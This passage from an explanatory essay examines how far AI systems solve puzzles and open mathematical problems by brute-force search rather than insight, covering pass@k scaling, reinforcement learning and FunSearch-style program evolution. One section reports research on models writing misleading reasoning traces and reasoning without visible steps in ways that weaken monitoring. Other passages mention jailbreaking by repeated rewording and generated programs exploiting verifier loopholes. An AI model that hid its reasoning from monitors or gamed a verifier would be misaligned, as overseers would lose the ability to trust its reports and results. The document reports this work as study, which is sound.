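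Most problems have no moves to count, so researchers have to judge the solution as a whole. Han, Xia and colleagues (2025) did this in *Creativity or Brute Force?* with 242 mathematical and 236 logical brainteasers from Braingle, a puzzle website. They call a solution creative if it depends on an insight, such as spotting a pattern, reframing the problem or finding a shortcut, and brute-force if it goes through the possibilities until one works. They list code, guess-and-check and calculations too long for a person as typical signs of brute force.

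In one of the puzzles, Sandy and Sue each have a whole number of dollars, at most a million. If Sue gave Sandy a certain sum, they would have the same amount. If Sandy gave Sue that sum instead, Sue would have twice as much as Sandy. Moving the first digit of Sue's amount to the end gives Sandy's amount.

OpenAI's o3 worked out that Sue has 7*k* dollars and Sandy 5*k* for some whole number *k*. It then wrote that "a direct check" gave the answer, which Han and colleagues took to mean that it had tried the possible values of *k*, of which there are 142,857.

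The shorter solution describes the movement of the digit with algebra. If Sue's amount has *n* digits, starts with *d* and continues with *R*, it equals *d* × 10^(*n* − 1) + *R*, and Sandy's equals 10*R* + *d*. Since Sandy has five sevenths of Sue's amount,

65*R* = *d* × (5 × 10^(*n* − 1) − 7).

The left side is divisible by 13, so the right side must be too. Up to the limit of a million, that happens only when *n* is 6. The equation then simplifies to 5*R* = 38,461 × *d*, so *d* is 5 and *R* is 38,461. Sue has $538,461 and Sandy has $384,615. o3 found this algebra when the prompt discouraged brute force.

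Han and colleagues used o3 to label solutions from seven models, including o3 itself, and the solutions published on Braingle. The table shows how often a model used brute force when the published solution didn't.

| Model | Mathematical puzzles | Logical puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 9.5% | 15.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 31.2% | 32.4% |

The reverse happened on 7.5% of the mathematical puzzles, where the published solution used brute force and o3's didn't. In total, o3 used brute force on 13% of these puzzles and the human authors on 11%. The gap was wider on the logical puzzles, at about 18% for o3 and 8.5% for the human authors. These figures probably understate how much the human authors relied on brute force, because a published solution leaves out the guesses its author made before finding the neat argument.

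Brute force can be the sensible choice, as with the remainder puzzle. In one logic puzzle, four students each get a different grade, so there are only 24 arrangements to check. A solver that goes through them has not necessarily missed an insight, and the labels alone don't distinguish such cases from the one with Sandy and Sue.

Another prompt told the models that they would get no credit for unnecessary brute force. On the mathematical puzzles, this reduced o3's figure from 9.5% to 4.2%, while its accuracy stayed at 79.6%. DeepSeek-V3's figure fell only from 31.2% to 28.4%. One explanation is that o3 could often find a better method but didn't look for one until prompted. But the judge saw only the final solutions, so o3 may still have used brute force in its hidden reasoning and then written up the result more elegantly.

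The labels also vary with the judge. In another puzzle, the solver has to arrange the digits 1, 1, 3, 3, 7, 7, 9 and 9 so that the whole number and every pair of neighbouring digits are prime both forwards and backwards. There are 2,520 arrangements. In a valid one, a 9 can stand only next to a 7, because 91, 39 and 99 are not prime. Working through the consequences leaves nine arrangements to test.

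o3 divided the human solution into seven steps and labeled two of them creative, while DeepSeek-R1 divided it into eight and labeled four creative, including the statement of the final answer. On the human solutions to the hardest mathematical puzzles, o3 labeled an average of 2.1 steps creative and DeepSeek-R1 labeled 3.9. Because the two judges' labels differ this much, the percentages are better for comparing models under the same judge than for measuring how creative any one model is.

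### What the written reasoning leaves out

Companies often show only a summary of a model's trace. Chen and colleagues excluded 13 of their 27 models for this reason. Bai and colleagues kept the Gemini models and built their trees from the summaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro's trees had about two first moves per open problem, compared with six to eight in Kimi's full traces. Gemini may have searched more narrowly, or the summaries may have left out failed ideas. A summary that included only the right move would raise the score in the earlier example from 45 to 100 without any change in the search. The summaries OpenAI released with its proofs are weak evidence for the same reason.

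A complete trace can also mislead, because a model may settle on an answer internally and then write a plausible argument for it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found misleading traces in four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, even when the models needed to write out their reasoning to find the answer.

*Monitoring Monitorability* reports more favourable results for the leading models, whose traces were generally, though not perfectly, informative. Longer traces were usually more informative. The paper is mainly about whether a monitor can detect properties of a model's behaviour, such as misconduct. Counting candidates is harder, because the count is wrong if the model leaves out a single attempt, whereas a monitor can catch misconduct from one revealing passage.

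Newer models also need to write less. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can do only a limited amount of computation in one step, so on hard problems it writes down intermediate results and reads them back. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved problems that take them about six minutes.

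In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI conclude that this trend will continue, with traces becoming harder to use for monitoring as models become more capable. They found that models reason better without written steps when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some changes to the network's design also improve this ability. They also found that a model can get better at controlling what appears in its trace through reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards for its outputs, or through training on text that other models wrote.

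Models still have limited control over their reasoning traces. When AISI told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning, recent models did better than older ones but struggled to keep it out of traces tens of thousands of words long. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

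Because of these limits, a trace is better evidence of trial and error than of reasoning. If a full trace contains 50 unrelated constructions that the model tried and dropped, that is fairly strong evidence of trial and error, because the model had to produce each one to write it down. If a trace goes straight to the right construction, the model may have reasoned well, remembered the answer or searched without writing. For agents that test candidates by running code, researchers can also check the computer's log, which lists every program the agent ran, including any the trace doesn't mention.

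## Whether success after many samples shows ability

Suppose a model solves a problem once in a thousand independent attempts. Whether this shows ability depends partly on how often blind guessing would succeed. In the remainder puzzle, which has a hundred candidates, blind guessing would be right about ten times in a thousand, so a model that was right once did worse than chance. But if a model that had never seen the 130-digit prime factors of RSA-260 wrote one down once in a thousand attempts, luck couldn't explain it.

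A single success also gives a poor estimate of the success rate. One success in a thousand attempts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180 (a 95% confidence interval). Another thousand attempts would have a 2.5% chance of producing a second success at the low end of that range, and over a 99% chance at the high end.

### From AlphaCode to ARC-AGI

In programming contests, entrants write a program that must pass hidden tests, and they see only one or two example tests in advance. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, had language models write up to a million programs per problem. Their system ran every program on the example tests, which eliminated about 99% of them. It then grouped the rest by their outputs on further inputs and submitted at most ten. The best version solved 21.0% of one set of problems with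 a thousand samples per problem, 26.2% with 10,000, 31.8% with 100,000 and 34.2% with a million. In ten simulated contests, it ranked on average just below the middle of the field.

Training mattered more to AlphaCode's success than the number of samples, although generating a million programs per problem resembles brute force. A smaller AlphaCode model pretrained on public code solved 12.4% of the problems with a thousand samples each, while the same model without pretraining solved only 10.5% with 100,000.

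Drawing many samples also makes it more likely that a wrong program will pass weak tests. Li and colleagues checked 50 programs that had passed the original tests and found that 62% were wrong. After they added tests and dropped poorly tested problems, the share of accepted programs that were wrong fell to 4%, although another 42% were too slow for the contest rules.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tried the same approach with ordinary open models. They measured *coverage*, the share of problems that at least one sample solves, which is pass@k averaged over the problems. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02% of contest programming problems with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000.

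Those tasks came with automatic tests. On mathematics problems without a verifier, most of the benefit disappeared. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the coverage of Llama-3-8B from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when Brown and colleagues picked one answer by voting, or with a model trained to score answers, the best success rate rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported solving 50% of a public set. He had GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs per puzzle and chose among them by checking whether they reproduced the examples. Each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points to the share of puzzles solved.

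In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a set of 100 ARC-AGI puzzles with six samples per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024, about 170 times as many. The two runs used 33 million and 5.7 billion tokens, or about 55,000 tokens per sample in both cases. A sample of that length can contain a good deal of reasoning and trial and error, so even six samples were a substantial search.

### Why coverage rises slowly

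Gemma-2B solved 7.1% of the contest problems with 10,000 attempts at each. If the problems had all been equally hard, with a 0.02% chance of success per attempt, it would have solved 86%, so they must have differed enormously in difficulty. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out mathematically why the spread of difficulty determines how the share of problems solved rises with more attempts.

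On a single problem where each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, which falls exponentially as *k* grows. Across a whole benchmark, the easy problems are soon solved, and most of those still unsolved after *k* attempts have a *p* below about 1/*k*. Suppose 40% of the problems have a *p* below 1%, 20% have one below 0.1%, and 10% have one below 0.01%. Then each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves the unsolved share. The share therefore follows a power law, proportional to *k*^(−*b*), where *b* is about 0.3 because 10^(−0.3) is about one half.

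Schaeffer and colleagues proved the general result. If the density of problems with success rate *p* is close to *C* × *p*^(*b* − 1) when *p* is small, then for large *k*

−log(average pass@k) ≈ *C* × Γ(*b*) × *k*^(−*b*),

where Γ(*b*), the gamma function, is a fixed number for a given *b*. The left side is almost equal to the unsolved share once that share is small. Under mild conditions the converse holds too, so a power law in the average implies this kind of spread.

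Their data fit the explanation. On each of 128 mathematics problems, the failure rate fell exponentially with more attempts, while the average across problems followed a power law. They found the same in tests of jailbreaking, where an attacker keeps rewording a harmful request until a model complies. The average failure rate fell faster than a power law only for a version of Llama 3, which complied with every request within the allowed number of attempts and so left no very hard cases.

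Each attempt is independent, so the last is no more likely to succeed than the first, even if a smooth curve over thousands of attempts looks like gradual progress on harder problems. The curve also doesn't guarantee that the remaining problems will ever be solved. If 10,000 attempts at a problem all fail, *p*, the chance of success on each attempt, is probably below 0.03%, but it could be one in a million or zero.

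### Base models that catch up

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a common way to train reasoning models. The model tries each training problem several times, a verifier checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before this training, called *base models*, with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. The table shows results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on competition mathematics problems held back from training.

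| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without adding new reasoning. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American school contest, the base model solved 23 at least once in up to 1,024 attempts. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. The base model also assigned a high probability to the trained model's answers, although this check covered only two problems. Distillation, which trains a model on the reasoning traces of a stronger one, did raise the success rate at every number of attempts.

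An example shows how the curves can cross. A model has two methods and picks one at random for each attempt. Method A always solves 80 of 100 problems, and method B always solves the other 20. If the model picks each half the time, its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@10 is 99.9%. Training then makes it pick A 99% of the time. Its pass@1 rises to 79%, but its pass@10 drops to 82%, because it now rarely uses method B, which the other 20 problems need.

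Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms. At 256 attempts on the held-out problems, three matched or slightly exceeded the base model and the other three did worse. The largest gain was 0.6 percentage points, too small to suggest much new ability.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone who guessed blindly 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right answer to a given question, so high coverage (the share of questions answered correctly at least once) takes little mathematical ability on this contest. Brown and colleagues found that Pythia-160M, a tiny model from 2023, gave a correct final answer to 0.27% of mathematics problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. On contest programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing the tests, every Pythia model scored zero. Guessing would explain this difference,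 but so would the models having seen too little code, which is the explanation Brown and colleagues suggest.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about guessing. They removed multiple-choice questions from the visual tests, and found that the curves also crossed in programming. They also read the solutions to the hardest mathematics problems the models had solved. On a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one valid argument for 24 out of 25. On the AIME, after they removed questions the model could guess without reasoning, it had one for five out of six. So guessing can't account for the whole result, though the AIME check is very small.

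*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning, are correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model up to 1,024 attempts on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The difference was less clear on two easier problem sets, and training brought no improvement on a set with many questions on physics, which the training data hadn't covered.

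Another language model judged the arguments, and its errors matter more as attempts accumulate. Suppose a model reaches the right answer 50 times by faulty reasoning, and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of such arguments. If its errors are independent, there is a 92% chance that it accepts at least one of the 50. Wen and colleagues had the judge check each argument several times and compared lenient and strict ways of combining the verdicts. The trained model stayed ahead on the AIME even when an argument counted only if every verdict was favourable. But if the judge mistook the base model's untidy arguments for wrong ones, it would exaggerate the gap between the models, and repeating the check wouldn't correct this.

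### Training that reaches new problems

Ordinary reinforcement learning can't learn from a problem that the model never solves, because no attempt earns a reward. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested a way around this using puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game about building factories that sort robots. They rewrote the puzzles in a programming notation that no model had seen. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts each. The researchers first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and later rewarded only programs that passed all of them. For about 450 steps of the second stage, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. Then the success rate rose sharply, and the trained model solved the whole test set.

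The base model might have solved some of these puzzles with far more attempts. But it failed all 12,800 attempts across the 100 test puzzles, which puts its average success rate below about 1 in 4,000. Raising that rate to near-certainty is, in practice, a new ability. However, the result concerns one family of artificial puzzles with unusually informative tests, and Sun and colleagues found that their models still did poorly on problems that needed a qualitatively different kind of solution.

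*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the sharpening account for short training on easy problems. In its sample of school word problems, 29 changed from wrong to right after training, but the base model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts. The study also found signs of modest real gains from longer training. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), also concludes that training mostly sharpens what the base model already does well, but may add new behaviour near the limit of its competence.

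A falling curve can also hide gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked the problems that a base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model stopped solving a larger number that it had solved before, so the total fell. Some of these changes may be due to chance. A problem that a model solves in 0.2% of attempts has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, so it can easily seem to become solvable when its success rate hasn't changed.

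Their training experiment is stronger evidence. In standard training, the model tries each problem eight times. If it solves a problem even once in eight attempts, it would almost certainly solve it in 256. Further practice on that problem can therefore hardly raise pass@256, but it can make the model's attempts more alike. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. On the 2025 AIME, a refined version of the method raised it from 53% to 63%, a gain of three problems out of 30, while standard training lowered it to 47%. On two larger sets, the refined method only matched the base model.

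Liu (2026) uses a theorem in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* to argue the opposite. Liu treats a model as a mixture of strategies, like methods A and B in the example above. If each strategy is the only one that solves certain problems, any change to the mixture that raises pass@1 must lower the chance of solving some other problem. If, in addition, the problems the base model solves least often depend only on strategies with below-average success, the base model must overtake the trained one at large *k*.

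The theorem explains how the curves cross, but it can't show that training never adds reasoning, because Liu assumes that training changes only how often the AI uses each strategy and can't add new strategies or improve the success rates of existing ones.

### A multiple-choice question and a long proof

The guessing objection is strongest on multiple-choice questions with four options. Suppose a trained model knows the answers to 70 of 100 such questions and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the other 30. It scores 70% however many attempts it gets. A base model that knows nothing and picks at random scores 25% with one attempt, 76% with five and 99% with sixteen. It overtakes the trained model at five attempts, but Yue and colleagues' reading would be wrong here because the base model has no ability for the trained one to lose. A measure that also required a correct argument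 would show the trained model ahead.

Guessing is very unlikely to produce a long formal proof, because Lean has to accept every step and a long random string has practically no chance of passing. Guessing is more plausible for short proofs, because Lean has commands that search for a proof automatically, and a model may guess the right one. If a base model produces a valid long proof once in a thousand attempts, it already has the ability to produce that proof, either by reasoning or from memory. Training that raises its success rate to one in two has made it more reliable, as Yue and colleagues would argue.

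Long proofs also show how much sharpening can achieve. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and the base model gets each one right 80% of the time, with no chance to correct mistakes. It completes the proof about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model completes it about once in 13 attempts. With a thousand attempts, the base model has a 1.4% chance of finding a proof, and the trained model is almost certain to find one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues more generally that training can enable a model to find proofs the base model would almost never find, even if it only improves skills the base model already has.

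### What a pass@k curve can establish

When a verifier rarely accepts wrong answers, a pass@k curve shows what share of problems a model can solve with that verifier and k samples. This is often what matters in practice. A mathematician who needs one proof, or an attacker who needs one working exploit, can discard 999 failures if checking them is easy. Someone who needs a correct answer on the first try, or has no way to recognise one, can't rely on a success rate of one in a thousand.

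Reliability needs a different measure. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the second model solves 50% and the first solves 10%. With ten attempts, the first solves 65% and the second still solves 50%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes reporting the share of problems that a model solves in at least a given fraction of attempts. With a threshold of 50%, the first model scores zero and the second scores 50%.

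At very large *k*, pass@k measures only whether the chance of success is above zero. A language model usually gives every possible next token some probability, so in principle it would eventually write any proof that fits within its length limit. Testers often exclude the least likely tokens, as Yue and colleagues did, which gives some proofs zero probability. The claim that a base model "already contains" a solution is therefore informative only when accompanied by the number of attempts and the sampling settings.

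The curve also doesn't show whether a success came from recall or reasoning. A memorised solution that appears once in a thousand attempts raises pass@k as much as a newly reasoned one. Comparing base and trained models doesn't settle the question, because training can make both recall and reasoning more reliable. Testers can reduce this uncertainty by using questions written after the model's training data ends and by reading the successful attempts.

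Most of these comparisons used open models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and none used the leading systems of late 2026. The equivalent experiment for a result like the Navier–Stokes proof would be to run the base model behind OpenAI's agents many times with the same budget, which would cost several million dollars a run.

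## Programs that propose and test candidates by the thousand

Unlike independent sampling, a program that repeatedly alters and rescores candidates builds on its earlier results. A language model can propose the changes, drawing on what it learned in training, but the scoring and the choice of what to keep are mechanical. This method therefore falls between brute force and guided search.

Proposing and testing candidates by the thousand suits problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. In the cap set problem, the candidates are sets of vectors with *n* entries, each 0, 1 or 2. A set is a cap set if no three different vectors in it add up to a multiple of 3 in every position, and the aim is to find the largest cap set. With two entries there are nine vectors, and the largest cap sets have four, such as 00, 01, 10 and 11. Adding 22 would break the rule, because 00, 11 and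 22 add up to 3 in both positions.

In 2023, mathematicians knew the largest possible size only for vectors with up to six entries. With eight entries there are around 3^1,600 candidates, but a computer can check one in almost no time. For any two vectors, only one third vector would break the rule, so a program can check a set of 512 vectors by going through its 130,816 pairs.

### How FunSearch works

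In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) worked on this problem with FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system. A person first writes a verifier and a skeleton, the fixed part of the program. The cap set skeleton adds vectors one at a time, always taking the highest-priority vector that doesn't break the rule. The model writes only the short function that gives each vector its priority. The starting version of that function gives every vector the same priority.

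In each round, the system picks two stored functions and puts them in a prompt, with the lower-scoring one labelled version 0 and the other version 1. The prompt ends with the heading of an empty version 2, which the model fills in. The verifier runs the new program and measures the cap sets it builds. If the program crashes, takes too long or returns an invalid set, the system discards it. Otherwise, the system stores it with its score and can use it in later prompts.

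FunSearch groups programs with identical scores and chooses a group with probability proportional to exp(*s*/*T*), where *s* is the group's score and *T* sets how much the score matters. If *T* is 10, a group that scores 500 is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 490. Within a group, shorter programs are more likely to be chosen. FunSearch also keeps several separate pools of programs, so that variants of one idea don't take over. Every four hours, it empties the worse half of the pools and restarts each with the best program from a surviving pool.

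FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors with eight entries, beating the previous record of 496. Only four of 140 runs found it. If each run tested about a million programs, as was typical for the paper's results, FunSearch succeeded about once per 35 million programs. Other problems needed far less repetition. For example, all ten runs on a problem about packing items into bins beat the standard rules.

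### AlphaEvolve and programs that search

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to FunSearch that uses stronger models, gives them more background in the prompt, and lets them edit whole files of up to hundreds of lines. The paper reports that thousands of model samples are enough, compared with millions for FunSearch.

Those figures leave out most of the trials. On many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for a construction instead of building it directly. Each program starts from the best construction so far and has a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. One program can test millions of candidates, so a thousand programs can test billions. The model's knowledge goes into designing these searches, which may still use a lot of trial and error.

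On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. It also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. To produce the search program that found the new method, the model made 15 successive changes to a standard optimisation program. People gave it some direction by asking in the prompt for solutions close to whole numbers and by having the verifier round the entries to whole or half numbers.

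In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several, but fell short on others. It sometimes struggled when the score didn't improve smoothly as candidates got better. For example, one problem asks for an arrangement of cylinders that all touch one another. Counting touching pairs would give a near miss no more credit than a bad arrangement, so the researchers scored the distances between cylinders instead, and the search became faster and more successful.

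Some programs also exploited loopholes in the verifier. For example, a verifier might test a condition at only some points when the condition has to hold everywhere.

Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that are within reach of existing mathematics but that people had missed because the right combination of standard ideas takes so long to find. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

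### Replacing the model

Control experiments can separate the model's contribution from the loop's. To test the model, researchers keep the verifier and budget fixed and replace the model with random mutation or a weaker model. To test the loop, they keep the model but give it the same starting prompt every time, which amounts to plain repeated sampling.

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) reports both kinds of test on a problem related to cap sets. A full-sized solution to this problem has 3,003 vectors. FunSearch normally used Codey, a Google coding model. StarCoder is an open model with 15 billion parameters. Each version had five runs.

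| Version | Runs that found a full-sized solution |
|---|---|
| Codey, complete loop | 2 of 5 |
| Codey, one earlier program per prompt | 1 of 5 |
| Codey, a single pool | 0 of 5 |
| Codey, same starting prompt every time | 0 of 5 |
| Codey, no skeleton | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder, complete loop | 0 of 5 |
| Random mutation, complete loop | 0 of 5 |

Two successes against none could easily be luck. If two equally good versions had two successes between them in ten runs, the first version would get both 22% of the time. The sizes of the solutions are better evidence. StarCoder's sets were large enough to improve on a previous record. Random mutation levelled off at least 240 vectors short of a full solution after more than 50 million programs, while the complete loop needed about two million to find one.

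The random version also had an advantage, because its designers knew some of FunSearch's best programs and had tuned the mutations to be able to reproduce those programs. Random mutations take much less computation than model samples, so the random version used less computation for the same number of programs, but the plateau suggests that more trials wouldn't have helped much.

People's choices were just as necessary. No run succeeded without the skeleton. The researchers also noticed that a program FunSearch wrote for a smaller version of the problem treated the 12 entries as four similar groups of three. They then restricted the search to solutions with that kind of symmetry. FunSearch had not solved the larger problem without this restriction. The result therefore needed the model, the human choice of representation and about two million trials, and the credit can't be meaningfully divided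 into percentages.

Davis (2024), a computer scientist at New York University, called the excitement about FunSearch unwarranted. He pointed out that the model is only a subroutine that generates mutations, and that nobody tells it what problem it is working on. Romera-Paredes and colleagues similarly describe it as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". But the control shows that those ideas were much more useful than random changes.

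Novikov and colleagues ran comparable tests of AlphaEvolve on matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. Results on both problems got worse when the model saw the same starting program every time. Using only a small model also worsened the results on matrix multiplication. They report the results only as curves averaged over three runs, so the size of each effect is hard to judge.

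More trials can sometimes make up for a weaker model. On one inequality, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as one that cost 15 to 30 times as much. The cheap model beat the published record and cost only a few dollars to run, roughly a tenth of the stronger model's cost. On a harder problem, it couldn't find the most elaborate constructions.

### Keeping the model and dropping the evolution

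*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested whether a complicated loop is worth having. It compared three methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, spending $20 per problem on each method. The first was ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, and the second was plain repeated sampling. The third, sequential sampling, had the model write 20 programs, then put three randomly chosen programs that had run successfully into the next prompt with their scores. It did this for ten rounds before starting afresh. The model therefore got feedback, but the method never favoured high-scoring programs.

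Plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four, probably with a smaller budget. The kissing number in 11 dimensions was a clear exception, where AlphaEvolve had found an arrangement of 593 spheres and none of the methods run on a $20 budget got beyond 438.

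The comparison has weaknesses. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, and the simple methods used only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while ShinkaEvolve also used some cheaper models. But in a separate test on ten optimisation tasks, where each method could write 50 programs per task, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

Feedback seems to matter more on some tasks. In ten machine learning competitions, plain sampling matched or beat a purpose-built system on two, and sequential sampling did so on six. Both simple methods needed an extra step in which the model read error messages and repaired its code, because its first programs almost never ran.

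*CodeEvolve* (2025) is evidence that the design of the loop can matter. Its system beat ShinkaEvolve and another open-source program, OpenEvolve, on six of nine problems with matched budgets. The comparison included only evolutionary systems, so it doesn't show that any of them beats plain sampling.

These findings don't necessarily contradict the FunSearch test, where plain sampling failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro may be able to write in one attempt what Codey could reach only through many small improvements. Evolution may also need more than $20 to help on problems like the kissing number. Gideoni and colleagues expect their results to hold at larger budgets and cite later work on formal proofs that spent hundreds of dollars per experiment.

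Selecting the highest scorer can even do harm if the scores are noisy. Gideoni and colleagues used several systems to design procedures for answering competition mathematics questions with a small model. Each system kept the procedure that scored best on 90 trial answers, and accuracy then fell by more than ten percentage points on new questions. A simple majority vote did better. Luck alone can produce a drop like this. If 50 procedures each had a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, the best of them would score about 62% on 90 answers, then about 50% on new questions.

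### What people supplied

The way people set up a problem can matter more than the search method. In one of the nine problems, from Fourier analysis, the goal is to find a function that makes a certain number as small as possible. The published record was 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve and all three $20 methods lowered it to 0.3521. All of them built the function from four terms. When Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight terms and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors, all three methods reached 0.3482 with the same budget, a further improvement about 20 times as large as the first.

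Prompts can also contain part of the solution. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles into a square includes hints about where to put large and small circles and which optimisation software to use. The system found its best known packing in three out of three runs with those hints, and in one out of three without them. Both simple methods did worse with the same hints, so giving every system the same expert prompt doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

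A hint can help even if it contains no method. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets in a grid of *q*² points. For every point in the grid, such a set must contain a line through that point, except possibly the point itself. At first, AlphaEvolve could leave out only about *q* log *q* points. The researchers then told it that leaving out about *q*^(3/2) was possible, without saying how, and it found constructions that did so. If *q* is 10,201, that is about a million points instead of 94,000, ignoring constant factors.

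Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. These experts were also searching, by proposing verifiers and learning from the results, but a count of the programs tested doesn't include that work.

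### Letting the model choose where to search

FunSearch uses a formula to choose which candidates to build on. *LLM-First Search* (Herr, Rocktäschel and Raileanu, 2025) leaves that choice to the model. At each step, the model judges whether the current line of search is worth continuing. If it is, the model scores the possible next moves and takes the best one, and the others go into a queue ordered by score. If it isn't, the search moves to the option at the front of the queue.

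They compared this with fixed search rules on two puzzles. In Countdown, the solver combines numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. In Sudoku, it fills a grid without repeating a number in any row, column or block. The same model scored the options in every method, so the methods differed mainly in how they chose where to search next. Best-first search always extends the option with the highest score, while Monte Carlo tree search also gives some preference to options it has tried less. The table shows the share of games won with OpenAI's o3-mini.

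| Puzzle | Best-first search | Monte Carlo tree search | Model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 5 numbers | 53% | 69% | 71% |
| Countdown, 7 numbers | 13% | 41% | 79% |
| Sudoku, 4 by 4 | 61% | 91% | 97% |
| Sudoku, 6 by 6 | 0% | 4% | 25% |

The model's advantage was largest on the harder puzzles. It was smaller with GPT-4o, a weaker model. GPT-4o won 47% of the seven-number Countdown games when it chose where to search and 33% with the best version of Monte Carlo tree search.

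Part of the difference may come from how the researchers tuned the fixed rule. Monte Carlo tree search has a constant that controls how strongly it favours less-tried options. Raising this constant from 0.5 to 1 cut GPT-4o's win rate on the small Sudoku from 100% to 2%. Herr and colleagues tested three values with GPT-4o and used the best one for o3-mini, where a different value might have worked better. The sample was also small, judging by the percentages, which match 9 or 19 games per puzzle type, each played five times.

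Both puzzles are easy for an ordinary program. Seven numbers allow at most about 2.6 billion sequences of operations, and a fast computer can try them all.

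## What the record on open mathematical problems shows

An AI system's solution to an open problem can involve two searches. The system may search through possible arguments and constructions for that problem, and someone may also have run it on a whole list of problems and reported the ones it solved. The second is a kind of exhaustive search, however well the system reasons about each problem.

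Suppose a model tries 650 open problems and solves six. It may have about a 1% chance of solving each problem, or it may be able to solve those six but not the other 644. A second run on the same problems would help show which is true.

### Working through a list

In early 2026, a public database of language models' attempts at Erdős problems, including failures, showed a success rate of about 1–2%. More than 600 of the problems were open, so even at this rate a model that tried them all would solve about six to thirteen.

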